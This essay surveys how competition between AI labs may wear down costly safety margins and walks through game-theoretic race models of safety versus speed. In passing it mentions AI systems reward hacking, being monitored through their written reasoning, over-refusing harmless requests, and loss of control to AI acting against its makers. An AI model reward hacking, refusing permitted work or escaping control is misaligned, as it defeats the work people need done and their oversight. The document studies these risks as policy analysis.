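# Competitive pressure and the erosion of costly safety margins in AI development

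## What safety margins are and why competition is said to wear them away

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as their developers and users intend. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs. None of them has a method that guarantees alignment, so they test a model before releasing it, monitor it while it runs, limit what it can do and fix it when it misbehaves. These practices take time, computing power or customers' patience, and a lab needs some of each in reserve because tests sometimes reveal problems nobody planned for.

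A long-standing argument in AI safety and governance holds that competition pushes labs to cut that spare capacity. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety even if they would prefer a lower level of risk. They described this as a collective action problem, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that none of the companies wants. A stronger version of the argument adds that labs will cut their spare capacity most just when AI systems become powerful enough for the cuts to be dangerous.

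### Managing alignment instead of solving it

Managed alignment means keeping imperfectly aligned AI systems acceptably safe through testing, monitoring, limits and correction, without a full solution to alignment. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes what a solution would require. (Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in these essays.) People would have solved the problem if they had built superintelligent AI agents, meaning agents vastly better than any human expert at almost any cognitive task, and could safely use their main abilities. They would also have to avoid loss of control, in which AI systems acting against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith considers the problem handled rather than solved if people have built the agents but can safely use them only for some tasks,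 such as mathematical research, or only inside very restrictive environments.

Handling is close to managed alignment, though managed alignment also covers today's less capable systems. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes the managed view. It argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe and that developers will need defence in depth, meaning several imperfect layers of protection before and after deployment, each catching some of what the others miss.

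The distinction between managing and solving is not sharp. A solution in Carlsmith's sense does not guarantee that people can safely build still more capable systems, or that a careful developer can keep pace with a reckless one. He does think safety must be "adequately competitive", meaning that it takes few enough resources, given the competitors who actually exist, that nobody loses control. Competition therefore matters even to people who hope for a solution, but it matters more under management, because a lab that manages must spend those resources again on every new model.

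### The capability frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, simplifies the problem by treating AI capability as a single line. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range ends at the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, and three things help. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation, which includes tests for dangerous abilities and forecasts about the next training run, shows the developer where the frontier and the end of the range lie. Capability restraint is the ability to slow down, stop or change course when the next step would go too far. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight for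 spotting it, and they must be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime ahead.

Without a solution that works at every level of capability, developers can only manage the risk within a safety range. Nobody knows exactly where that range ends, and the frontier keeps moving towards its limit. A developer therefore needs warning before it builds or releases the next system, and it must be able to stop long enough to act on that warning. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith expects AI systems to take over much of the alignment research, which would ease the shortage of human researchers, but thinks that the time available would still matter. AI labour could also make time scarcer. Carlsmith warns in *AI for AI safety* that the frontier could leave the safety range quickly if AI systems speed up capability research while safety research still moves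 at a human pace.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his picture is simplified. Capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and several developers with different frontiers and ranges act at once, so one developer's caution does not bind another. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* made a sharper objection, that what a company "could" deploy safely is ambiguous. It might mean what the company could deploy if it did everything right by the best current understanding, which the commenter thinks no company of more than about ten people ever does in a new field, or what it will manage in practice. The ambiguity matters for the argument about competition because a rushed lab can know every technique an unhurried lab knows and still have a shorter safety range in practice.

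### Four margins

A safety margin is the time, compute or caution that a lab keeps, or the use it forgoes, beyond what it would need to if nothing went wrong.

The most familiar safety margin is extra evaluation time. Pre-deployment evaluations test a model's abilities and behaviour before the lab releases it or uses it internally. Lab staff run some of these tests, and external evaluators such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute run others. If an evaluator's planned tests take four weeks and the lab allows six, the two extra weeks are a margin that leaves time to investigate unexpected results.

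Monitoring compute is the processing power a lab uses to watch its models. One model can read another's written reasoning and look for reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in a way the developers did not intend. Carlsmith lists this kind of monitoring among the jobs that AI systems already do. On an ordinary day, a lab might need to check only one record in ten. The capacity to check all of them is a safety margin, but the lab could use the same chips to serve customers.

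Cautious deployment means releasing a system to fewer people, for fewer tasks or under tighter limits than usually proves necessary. Askell and colleagues give the example of a cap on the speed of self-driving vehicles. The car could have safely gone faster on most journeys, but the developer accepts slower travel to avoid harm on the few where a higher speed would have been dangerous.

Refusals reduce how much people use a lab's model. A lab that wants its model to turn down nearly all harmful requests will usually have to accept some over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. The post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative limits that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer limits and reached more users. The post acknowledges that this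 is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways too.

Customers notice refusals immediately and can see when a product is slow or restricted, but they have almost no way to tell that a lab tested for four weeks when it could have tested for six.

### Tax, slack, race and lead

What a developer gives up in capability, speed, money or users to make a system safer is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an internet forum, measures it against the cost of building an unaligned alternative. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses, finding ways to get the tax paid and finding ways to reduce it.

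*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development effort and delay before release. It proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing power the safer model needs to match the unmodified one on a task. If the safer model must produce two answers each time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. How high a tax a lab can tolerate depends on what the model is used for. For a product with close competitors, even 10 percent may be prohibitive. According to the post, a tax of 1,000 percent could be tolerable for AI systems doing alignment research inside the lab, because work that would have cost 1 percent of a new system's development budget would then cost 11 percent.

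Slack is the amount of resources a lab can spend on safety without losing its position or its funding, so it limits the tax the lab can bear. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, uses the related term "safety budget" for how much usefulness a developer actually gives up for safety. A lab with plenty of slack may still have a small safety budget because its managers do not think the risk is serious.

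A race is a contest in which being earlier or better than rivals brings a large reward, and a lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, in months or in capability. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which companies still have an incentive to hurry, especially if the gaps between them are small. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing more strictly. They say an actor races only if its decisions about AI stem mainly from the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field) before others do. They doubted that such a race was under way when they wrote.

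A lead over competitors is one source of slack. A developer that is ahead can slow down and use the extra time for safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." A lab six months ahead can do this for at most six months before it falls behind. If every lab is hurrying, including those that hope to build a lead and later use it for safety, none may get very far ahead.

### Two ways a margin shrinks

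A safety margin is the difference between what a lab sets aside for safety and what is needed. It can shrink because the lab sets aside less, or because models become harder to make safe while the amount set aside stays the same.

A hypothetical lab allows ten weeks between the end of training and release. Its planned tests take six weeks if they find nothing alarming, which leaves four weeks to spare.

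| Case | Weeks available | Weeks needed if nothing goes wrong | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Same model, shorter schedule | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Stronger model, same schedule | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Stronger model, shorter schedule | 7 | 9 | −2 |

If the tests turn up something that takes three weeks to investigate, a lab with the original margin can investigate it and still release on time. A lab with a margin of one week must delay the release or ship with the question open, and the lab in the last row cannot even finish the planned tests. The loss in the third row is the easiest to overlook, because that lab has lost three quarters of its margin but can still truthfully say that it tests for as long as it ever did.

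How fast the need for safety investment grows depends on the problem. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) plots the safety investment a technology requires against its capability. For "once-and-done" problems, the curve flattens after someone finds the solution, as it did when builders learned to use fire-resistant materials. For ongoing problems such as computer security, it keeps rising because each change to the underlying systems creates new vulnerabilities. Most real cases mix the two. Cotton-Barratt expects the ratio of safety spending to capability spending to peak before a technology matures, and he thinks the difficulty of coordinating developers to pay for safety depends largely on how high and sudden that peak is. Developers should find it fairly easy to meet a requirement that never exceeds 0.1 percent of capability spending, but meeting one that reaches a thousand times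 capability spending would take very serious coordination.

The time needed for safety work can also fall. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, but about three months by the time of ChatGPT, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. A shorter schedule therefore doesn't prove that a developer has a smaller safety margin. The post also warns against extrapolating from this improvement, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and the infrastructure for those was still in development.

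### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Keeping imperfectly aligned systems safe requires margins.
2. Margins are costly.
3. When one lab pays for its margins and a rival does not, the rival gains.
4. As AI systems become more capable, the prize for being ahead grows along with the danger.
5. Labs therefore cut their margins when they need them most.

The fifth step follows from the other four only if the growing prize outweighs the growing danger in the labs' decisions.

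The evidence for step 1 comes from cases in which longer testing or closer monitoring caught a problem, or would have caught it. Step 2 has to be checked by measuring costs, and it is false of some alignment work. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* puts the development cost of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, at very roughly 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's own. But most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without this training, so the training more than paid for itself. Spare weeks and spare monitoring capacity don't increase sales in this way, so step 2 depends on the costs of the margins themselves.

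The relevant evidence for step 3 is how customers and investors behave, how long labs test when a competitor is close, and what has happened in other industries where safety costs money. Askell and colleagues say the step depends on a first-mover advantage, which they admit may not exist, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research and often do better. The rival view is that a lab gains by keeping its safety margins because customers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products. Askell and colleagues accept that these incentives exist but judge them weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the company may not bear the cost of harm to people who never bought the product.

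Formal models and experiments with people in race games address step 4. Many who favour racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the resulting incentives as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject that model. Two actors get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these payoffs matters, and it means that each actor does better by racing, whatever the other does.

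The opposing view is that shared danger restrains everyone, because a catastrophe would also destroy whatever the winner gained. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if the first country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 percent if its competitor builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing anyway, the first country has a strong reason to rush too. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both countries rush and one where neither does, and what each side expects of the other can determine which occurs. Carlsmith adds that this reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the danger.

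Step 5 calls for observations over time: testing schedules from one model to the next, revisions to the labs' written safety commitments, and, as counterevidence, delays that labs accepted to their own disadvantage. These records show whether margins shrank but not, by themselves, why. Another rival view is that margins shrink for reasons other than competition. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) name race dynamics as a pressure to deploy before adequate testing, but they list corporate indifference as a separate cause. Redwood Research likewise separates the reasonable developer forced to act by a competitor from the developer that gives the risk a low priority. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* adds that even a company with no competitors loses revenue for every day it holds back a model customers would pay for. A shortened test schedule therefore supports the competitive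 argument only if the lab would have tested for longer had its rivals been further behind.

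## Race models in which safety costs speed

Mathematical models let researchers compare how a lab would act if its rivals were closer or further behind, which they cannot test by rerunning a real lab's history. The modeller decides what the developers want and how much safety slows them down, then changes the number of developers or the gaps between them and works out how much safety each would choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, and much of the later work starts from it. The results identify the conditions under which competition would reduce safety, but they are not evidence of how labs behave.

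### Teams, capability and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper that reuses the model, interprets as how quickly a firm could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's safety level s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, with probability 1 − s, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

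A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if a competitor won has high enmity in this sense, even if its staff like the competitor.

Each team draws its capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, μ measures how much skill and resources matter compared with cutting corners. Differences in capability usually outweigh any gain from carelessness when μ is 10, but the most careless team nearly always wins when μ is 0.1.

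Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

### Choosing safety without knowing who is ahead

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position, so there should be one safety level s that none of them wants to depart from. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

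A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. It gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival wins, so winning is worth se more than losing. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ.

The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of destroying its own prize. The expected cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

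se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This agrees with the equation in the paper.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. The probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent, although the teams are no more reckless by temperament and no less able. A team gains the same amount from lowering safety in both races, but the added risk deters it less in the larger one, because it has only a one-in-five chance of winning and its AI will seldom be the one that carries that risk.

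### A lead as a budget for safety

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning.

To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

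s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, again with a maximum of 1, and this too is the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would accept almost any risk for a chance of winning, and the leader can take only the precautions that leave it level with a rival that takes none. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. That would be worth 0.3 to it, no more than letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

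Capability and safety count in the same units, so the leader can give up some of its advantage to take precautions and still finish first. Lower enmity lets it take more precautions, since the follower is less willing to gamble. This is the formal counterpart of Carlsmith's "burning a lead". The leader chooses more safety when its rival is further behind. If two leaders have the same capability of 0.9 and the same enmity of 1, the one with a rival at 0.85 chooses a safety level of 0.05, and the one with a rival at 0.4 chooses 0.5, even though their own abilities and wishes are identical.

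The leading team also has less room for safety as more teams compete. With n teams, its average lead over the second-best team is μ/(n + 1), so when μ = 1 the lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

### What more information does

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out an intermediate case, in which each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It then chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), again up to 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half its capability, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster for a race between two teams:

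| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, a result Armstrong and colleagues found to hold generally. Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on the setting, but public knowledge is worse when capability matters a great deal. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often.

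Private knowledge also creates the only exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

The model covers information about who is ahead, not about what precautions anyone takes, so this result is not an argument against openness in general. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams would need to agree on a safer race. Labs today also cannot easily avoid learning who is ahead, since competing products are on sale and anyone can compare them.

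### When markets, courts and regulators hold safety up

In this model, a team's only reason to invest in safety is to avoid ruining its own prize. Real companies also face pressure from customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues describe when that pressure can be enough to make them invest in safety.

Market pressure works if the company and its customers both know how safe the product is, and if customers pay less for an unsafe product or refuse to buy it. The company must also expect to be in business long enough for its reputation to matter. Customers who cannot judge a product in advance may still learn from its accidents, but that is little use if the first serious accident is irreversible.

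Liability works if a court can trace the harm to a company that is able to pay. Once the damages exceed everything the company owns, a larger disaster costs it nothing more. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are also too diffuse to trace to one company. Regulation requires officials who can measure the risk and keep up with the technology, and companies that cannot escape the rules by moving abroad. Askell and colleagues doubted in 2019 that AI met these conditions, partly because even the developers could not measure the risks of their own systems well.

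They use the pharmaceutical industry to test their argument. Reaching the market early is valuable there too, yet drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures, which raises the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. In terms of Armstrong's model, society has set a minimum value of s, and companies compete only above it.

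Competition can do more damage where the minimum safety standard is low. Askell and colleagues argue that a company certain to be first would invest in safety only as much as its customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. A company with rivals invests less because speed is more valuable to it. When it cuts its safety investment, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. In the worst case, the companies keep cutting until winning is barely worthwhile.

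A company should keep up its safety if doing so has a higher expected payoff than cutting it, given the probability p that its rival keeps up its own. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma (3 points each if both are careful, 2 each if neither is, 4 and 0 if only one is careless), carelessness has the higher expected payoff for every value of p, so confidence in the rival is not enough to make care the better choice. If the points are treated as real quantities and a regulator fines carelessness 1.5 of them, being careful is worth 3p and being careless is worth 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), so care has the higher expected payoff when p is above 0.5. The fine therefore gives a company reason to be careful only if it thinks its rival will probably be careful too.

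Askell and colleagues argue that a company is more likely to cooperate on safety if it trusts the others, if it gains a lot when all of them are cautious, if it loses little by being the only cautious one, if it gains little by exploiting a cautious rival, and if everyone is harmed when all of them are careless. They acknowledge that treating safety as a choice between cooperating and defecting is too simple, because companies can invest more or less in it, and a company may underinvest without noticing because it failed to foresee the consequences.

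### Where unsafe play spreads

Companies can pick up habits by copying competitors that are doing well, as well as by calculation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this in *To regulate or not* using evolutionary game theory. Their simulated developers race each other and tend to imitate those with higher payoffs.

A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions in every round. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, v. Each round brings in some revenue, and the team that finishes first collects a much larger prize. With probability r, an unsafe team suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. In the main version of the model, the disaster harms only the team that caused it.

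If the race is short and the prize is large, the revenue and the cost of precautions barely matter. The payoffs for v = 1.5 and r = 0.6, scaled so that two safe teams get 1 each, are then as follows.

| Own play | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Two safe teams split the prize and get 1 each. An unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize and collects it 1.5 times as fast, which would be worth 3, but it escapes disaster only 40 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 1.2. Two unsafe teams split the prize and expect 0.6 each. Each team therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been safe.

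Two unsafe teams get v(1 − r) each, so mutual safety is better for both when r is above 1 − 1/v. To find which strategy spreads more easily, Han and colleagues compare the sums of the two rows. The safe row adds up to 1 and the unsafe row to 3v(1 − r), so unsafe play spreads more easily when r is below 1 − 1/(3v).

At v = 1.5, unsafe play spreads and benefits the developers when the risk is below 0.33, a range Han and colleagues call the innovation zone. When the risk is above 0.78, the danger to each developer is so great that safe play spreads without outside help. The range between is what they call the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads although all the developers would do better if they were all safe. With five teams, the upper boundary rises to 0.94 because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The lower boundary stays the same.

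The name "innovation zone" can mislead because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to the public. They also treat a prize that arrives sooner as worth proportionally more. They tested a version in which a disaster also eliminates some or all of the rival's earnings, but the boundaries for short races stayed the same because a safe team that is losing to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose.

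They also tested a retaliatory strategy, in which some of the simulated developers played safe in the first round and then copied their opponent's previous move. This strategy often sustains cooperation when people meet repeatedly, but in a short race it did not move the boundaries, because a team that plays safe for even one round against an unsafe opponent falls behind and never collects the prize.

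In long races, where the prize is so distant that each round's revenue matters more, safe and retaliating developers take over at the same 0.6 risk at which unsafe play dominates short races. The extra speed matters little, and the chance of getting caught and losing that round's revenue keeps unsafe play in check. Han and colleagues also find a range of low risks in which developers would be better off being less cautious.

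The developers in this model are all equally likely to meet one another. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed them in networks instead. A regular grid, where everyone has four neighbours, made almost no difference. Networks where a few developers have far more connections than the rest produced much less unsafe play in short races, and the dilemma zone shrank. The best-connected developers tended towards safety in short races. When the modellers fixed a small number of these developers as permanently safe, others followed, but fixing too few did not have this effect.

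This result is hopeful for anyone who wants to start with the most influential companies, but it depends on well-connected developers earning more. The benefit largely vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections. Their networks also have at least 100 members, while only a handful of labs compete to build the most capable AI, and influence may not spread the same way among so few.

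### Splitting an industry among more developers

Adding a team to Armstrong's race also adds that team's capability, so it is hard to tell whether the extra danger comes from greater rivalry or from more total resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) separate the two effects in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

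The intuition is easier to see in a simpler contest, where a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm that already supplies half of that speed gains less from going faster, because much of its added speed only competes with its own existing speed. At the same total, one more unit of speed raises the chance of winning 1.6 times as much for a firm with a fifth of the total as for a firm with half.

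Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it, but the firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe will affect a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that face the same chance of total loss whether they move or wait, because the catastrophe cancels out when they compare the two options.

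The critical number of firms matters for policy on computing power, which governments could restrict to try to slow all firms down. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but safer when there are few, because each firm can then increase safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

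In the 2026 model, if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Armstrong's race with public capabilities, by contrast, a leader that exceeded its safety budget would lose. The results differ partly because the highest score always wins in Armstrong's model, whereas speed in the 2026 model only improves a firm's chances, so a slower firm may still come first.

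### One prize

All these models reward whoever arrives first, and their results weaken as that reward shrinks. In Han and colleagues' model, for example, safe play recovers in long races, where ordinary revenue matters more than the prize.

In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, firms deploy too early when the first one gains an advantage, and more so when their technologies are similar. But being first may also be a disadvantage, because a firm that waits can learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them. Competition can then lead to too little deployment rather than too much. Which happens with AI depends on how long customers stay with the first good product and how quickly others can copy it, and a theoretical model can't determine either.

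A windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to share extremely large profits, can also reduce enmity by changing the prize. If the prize is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, enmity (e) is 1. If the winner must give 20 of it to the loser, winning is worth 80 and losing is worth 20. The difference is 60 out of 80, so e falls to 0.75. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.3. The effect is modest and depends on the loser believing that the winner will pay.

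### Safety that always costs speed

In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. InstructGPT, discussed in the first section, is a counterexample, because its alignment training made it more attractive to customers. If the first 0.4 of safety does not slow a team down and only the rest does, then at full enmity a leader with a lead of 0.3 can now choose a safety level of 0.7. The last 0.3 uses up its lead, so a follower that drops every precaution that slows it down can only draw level. Even a leader with no lead keeps the first 0.4.

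In this version, competition erodes only the precautions that come at the expense of speed, so the models are more relevant to safety margins, which bring in no customers, than to safety work in general. Askell and colleagues need a weaker assumption than Armstrong's. They assume only that money spent on safety, though it may add to speed, adds less than the same money spent elsewhere.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour could lengthen a race, for instance if its discovery sets development back, and that their model omits this possibility. If a failure delays a lab longer than precautions would have, a lab that only wanted to be fast would take the precautions.

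Armstrong's model also assumes that a team loses nothing by waiting, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. This assumption makes rivalry the source of the whole shortfall in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead divides the pressure to race into a firm's preference for earlier rewards (which even a firm without rivals has), the danger it imposes on others, and the contest for the prize.

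### A single choice of safety

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, but real labs choose again with every model and can watch what their rivals do in between. Askell and colleagues expect this repetition to encourage safety, because a company that cuts corners risks retaliation later, and they warn that one-off games make the problem look harder than it is. Repetition doesn't help in Han and colleagues' short races, where a single round decides who wins and retaliation comes too late. It should therefore encourage safety among labs that expect to compete for many years over ordinary revenue, but do little among labs that believe the next model or two will decide the winner.

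Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium in small steps, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. They model only the equilibrium, so their formulas cannot show whether a team would slow down as the danger became visible. Answering that question requires a model in which firms adjust their speed over time, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

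## Models of whether rising danger slows or speeds the race

The claim that labs cut their safety margins most when the stakes are highest depends on whether the growing prize outweighs the growing danger in their decisions. Several recent models raise the danger while holding the prize fixed. In some, self-interested developers then slow down. In another, the size of the catastrophe does not affect their speed, but under one further assumption a larger catastrophe makes them speed up.

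### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change it after seeing what its rival has done. A firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability.

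A safety threshold also rises, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. It marks the most capable system that safety research and institutions can handle, much like the end of Carlsmith's safety range. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever is ahead. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the hazard, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

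Each firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. If both race, they advance at full speed forever. If both pace, they slow to speed g and move along the threshold, so that safety work can keep up.

The simplest case has the same hazard, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level and exactly on the threshold, and discount future profits at a rate r. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, and the hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is then worth this many years of current profit to each firm:

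1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no hazard:

1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by pacing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1 a year, profits grow by 10 percent a year in a race and 5 percent under pacing, so pacing is worth more if the hazard is above 5 percent a year.

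That calculation compares two outcomes for the pair, but it does not show whether either firm would keep pacing if it could gain by breaking away. To answer this, Fudenberg and Koh derive two equilibrium cutoffs, and the lower one is the same formula, (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that starts level can always race on its own, and it will earn at least the joint-racing value whatever its rival does, because a slower rival only adds to its profits. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm will break away.

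The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. If the leader briefly slows to the threshold's speed, it avoids the hazard for that time but gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. When both firms slow down, each recovers part of its loss because its rival is also advancing more slowly. A leader that slows alone recovers nothing, so slowing is worthwhile only at a higher hazard.

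With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the cutoffs are 5 and 15 percent a year. The values below also assume a discount rate of 25 percent.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing (years of profit) | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9 | 5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing only |

At 10 percent, each firm wants to slow down if its rival will and to race if its rival won't, as in Carlsmith's two-country example. Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical case in this middle range. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and both then race, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference means the leader will slow down only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up.

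A hazard above the lower cutoff does not make firms pace from every starting point. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent and two level firms have already gone past the threshold. To pace, they must first pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues throughout the pause. With the numbers above, the wait is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 1.8 years, so the frontier must be no more than 11 months of full-speed progress ahead of safety. If it is further ahead, both firms race for ever, even though they would have paced if they had considered pacing earlier.

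In a more realistic version of the model, the hazard rises as the frontier moves further from safety. Fudenberg and Koh convert this rising hazard into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The two cutoffs then still apply. Patient firms are more willing to pace in this version because they give more weight to the high hazards late in a race. Faster safety research also encourages pacing, because firms give up less growth by doing it. With a constant hazard and g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 6 percent.

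Greater danger on its own therefore favours restraint in this model, while a larger prize favours racing. When both grow, the pressure to race increases only if the reward for being ahead grows faster than the danger. For example, pacing is possible when the hazard is 6 percent. If α and β then double as AI becomes more valuable, but the hazard rises only to 9 percent, the lower cutoff rises to 10 percent and only racing remains. If the hazard also doubles, pacing remains possible.

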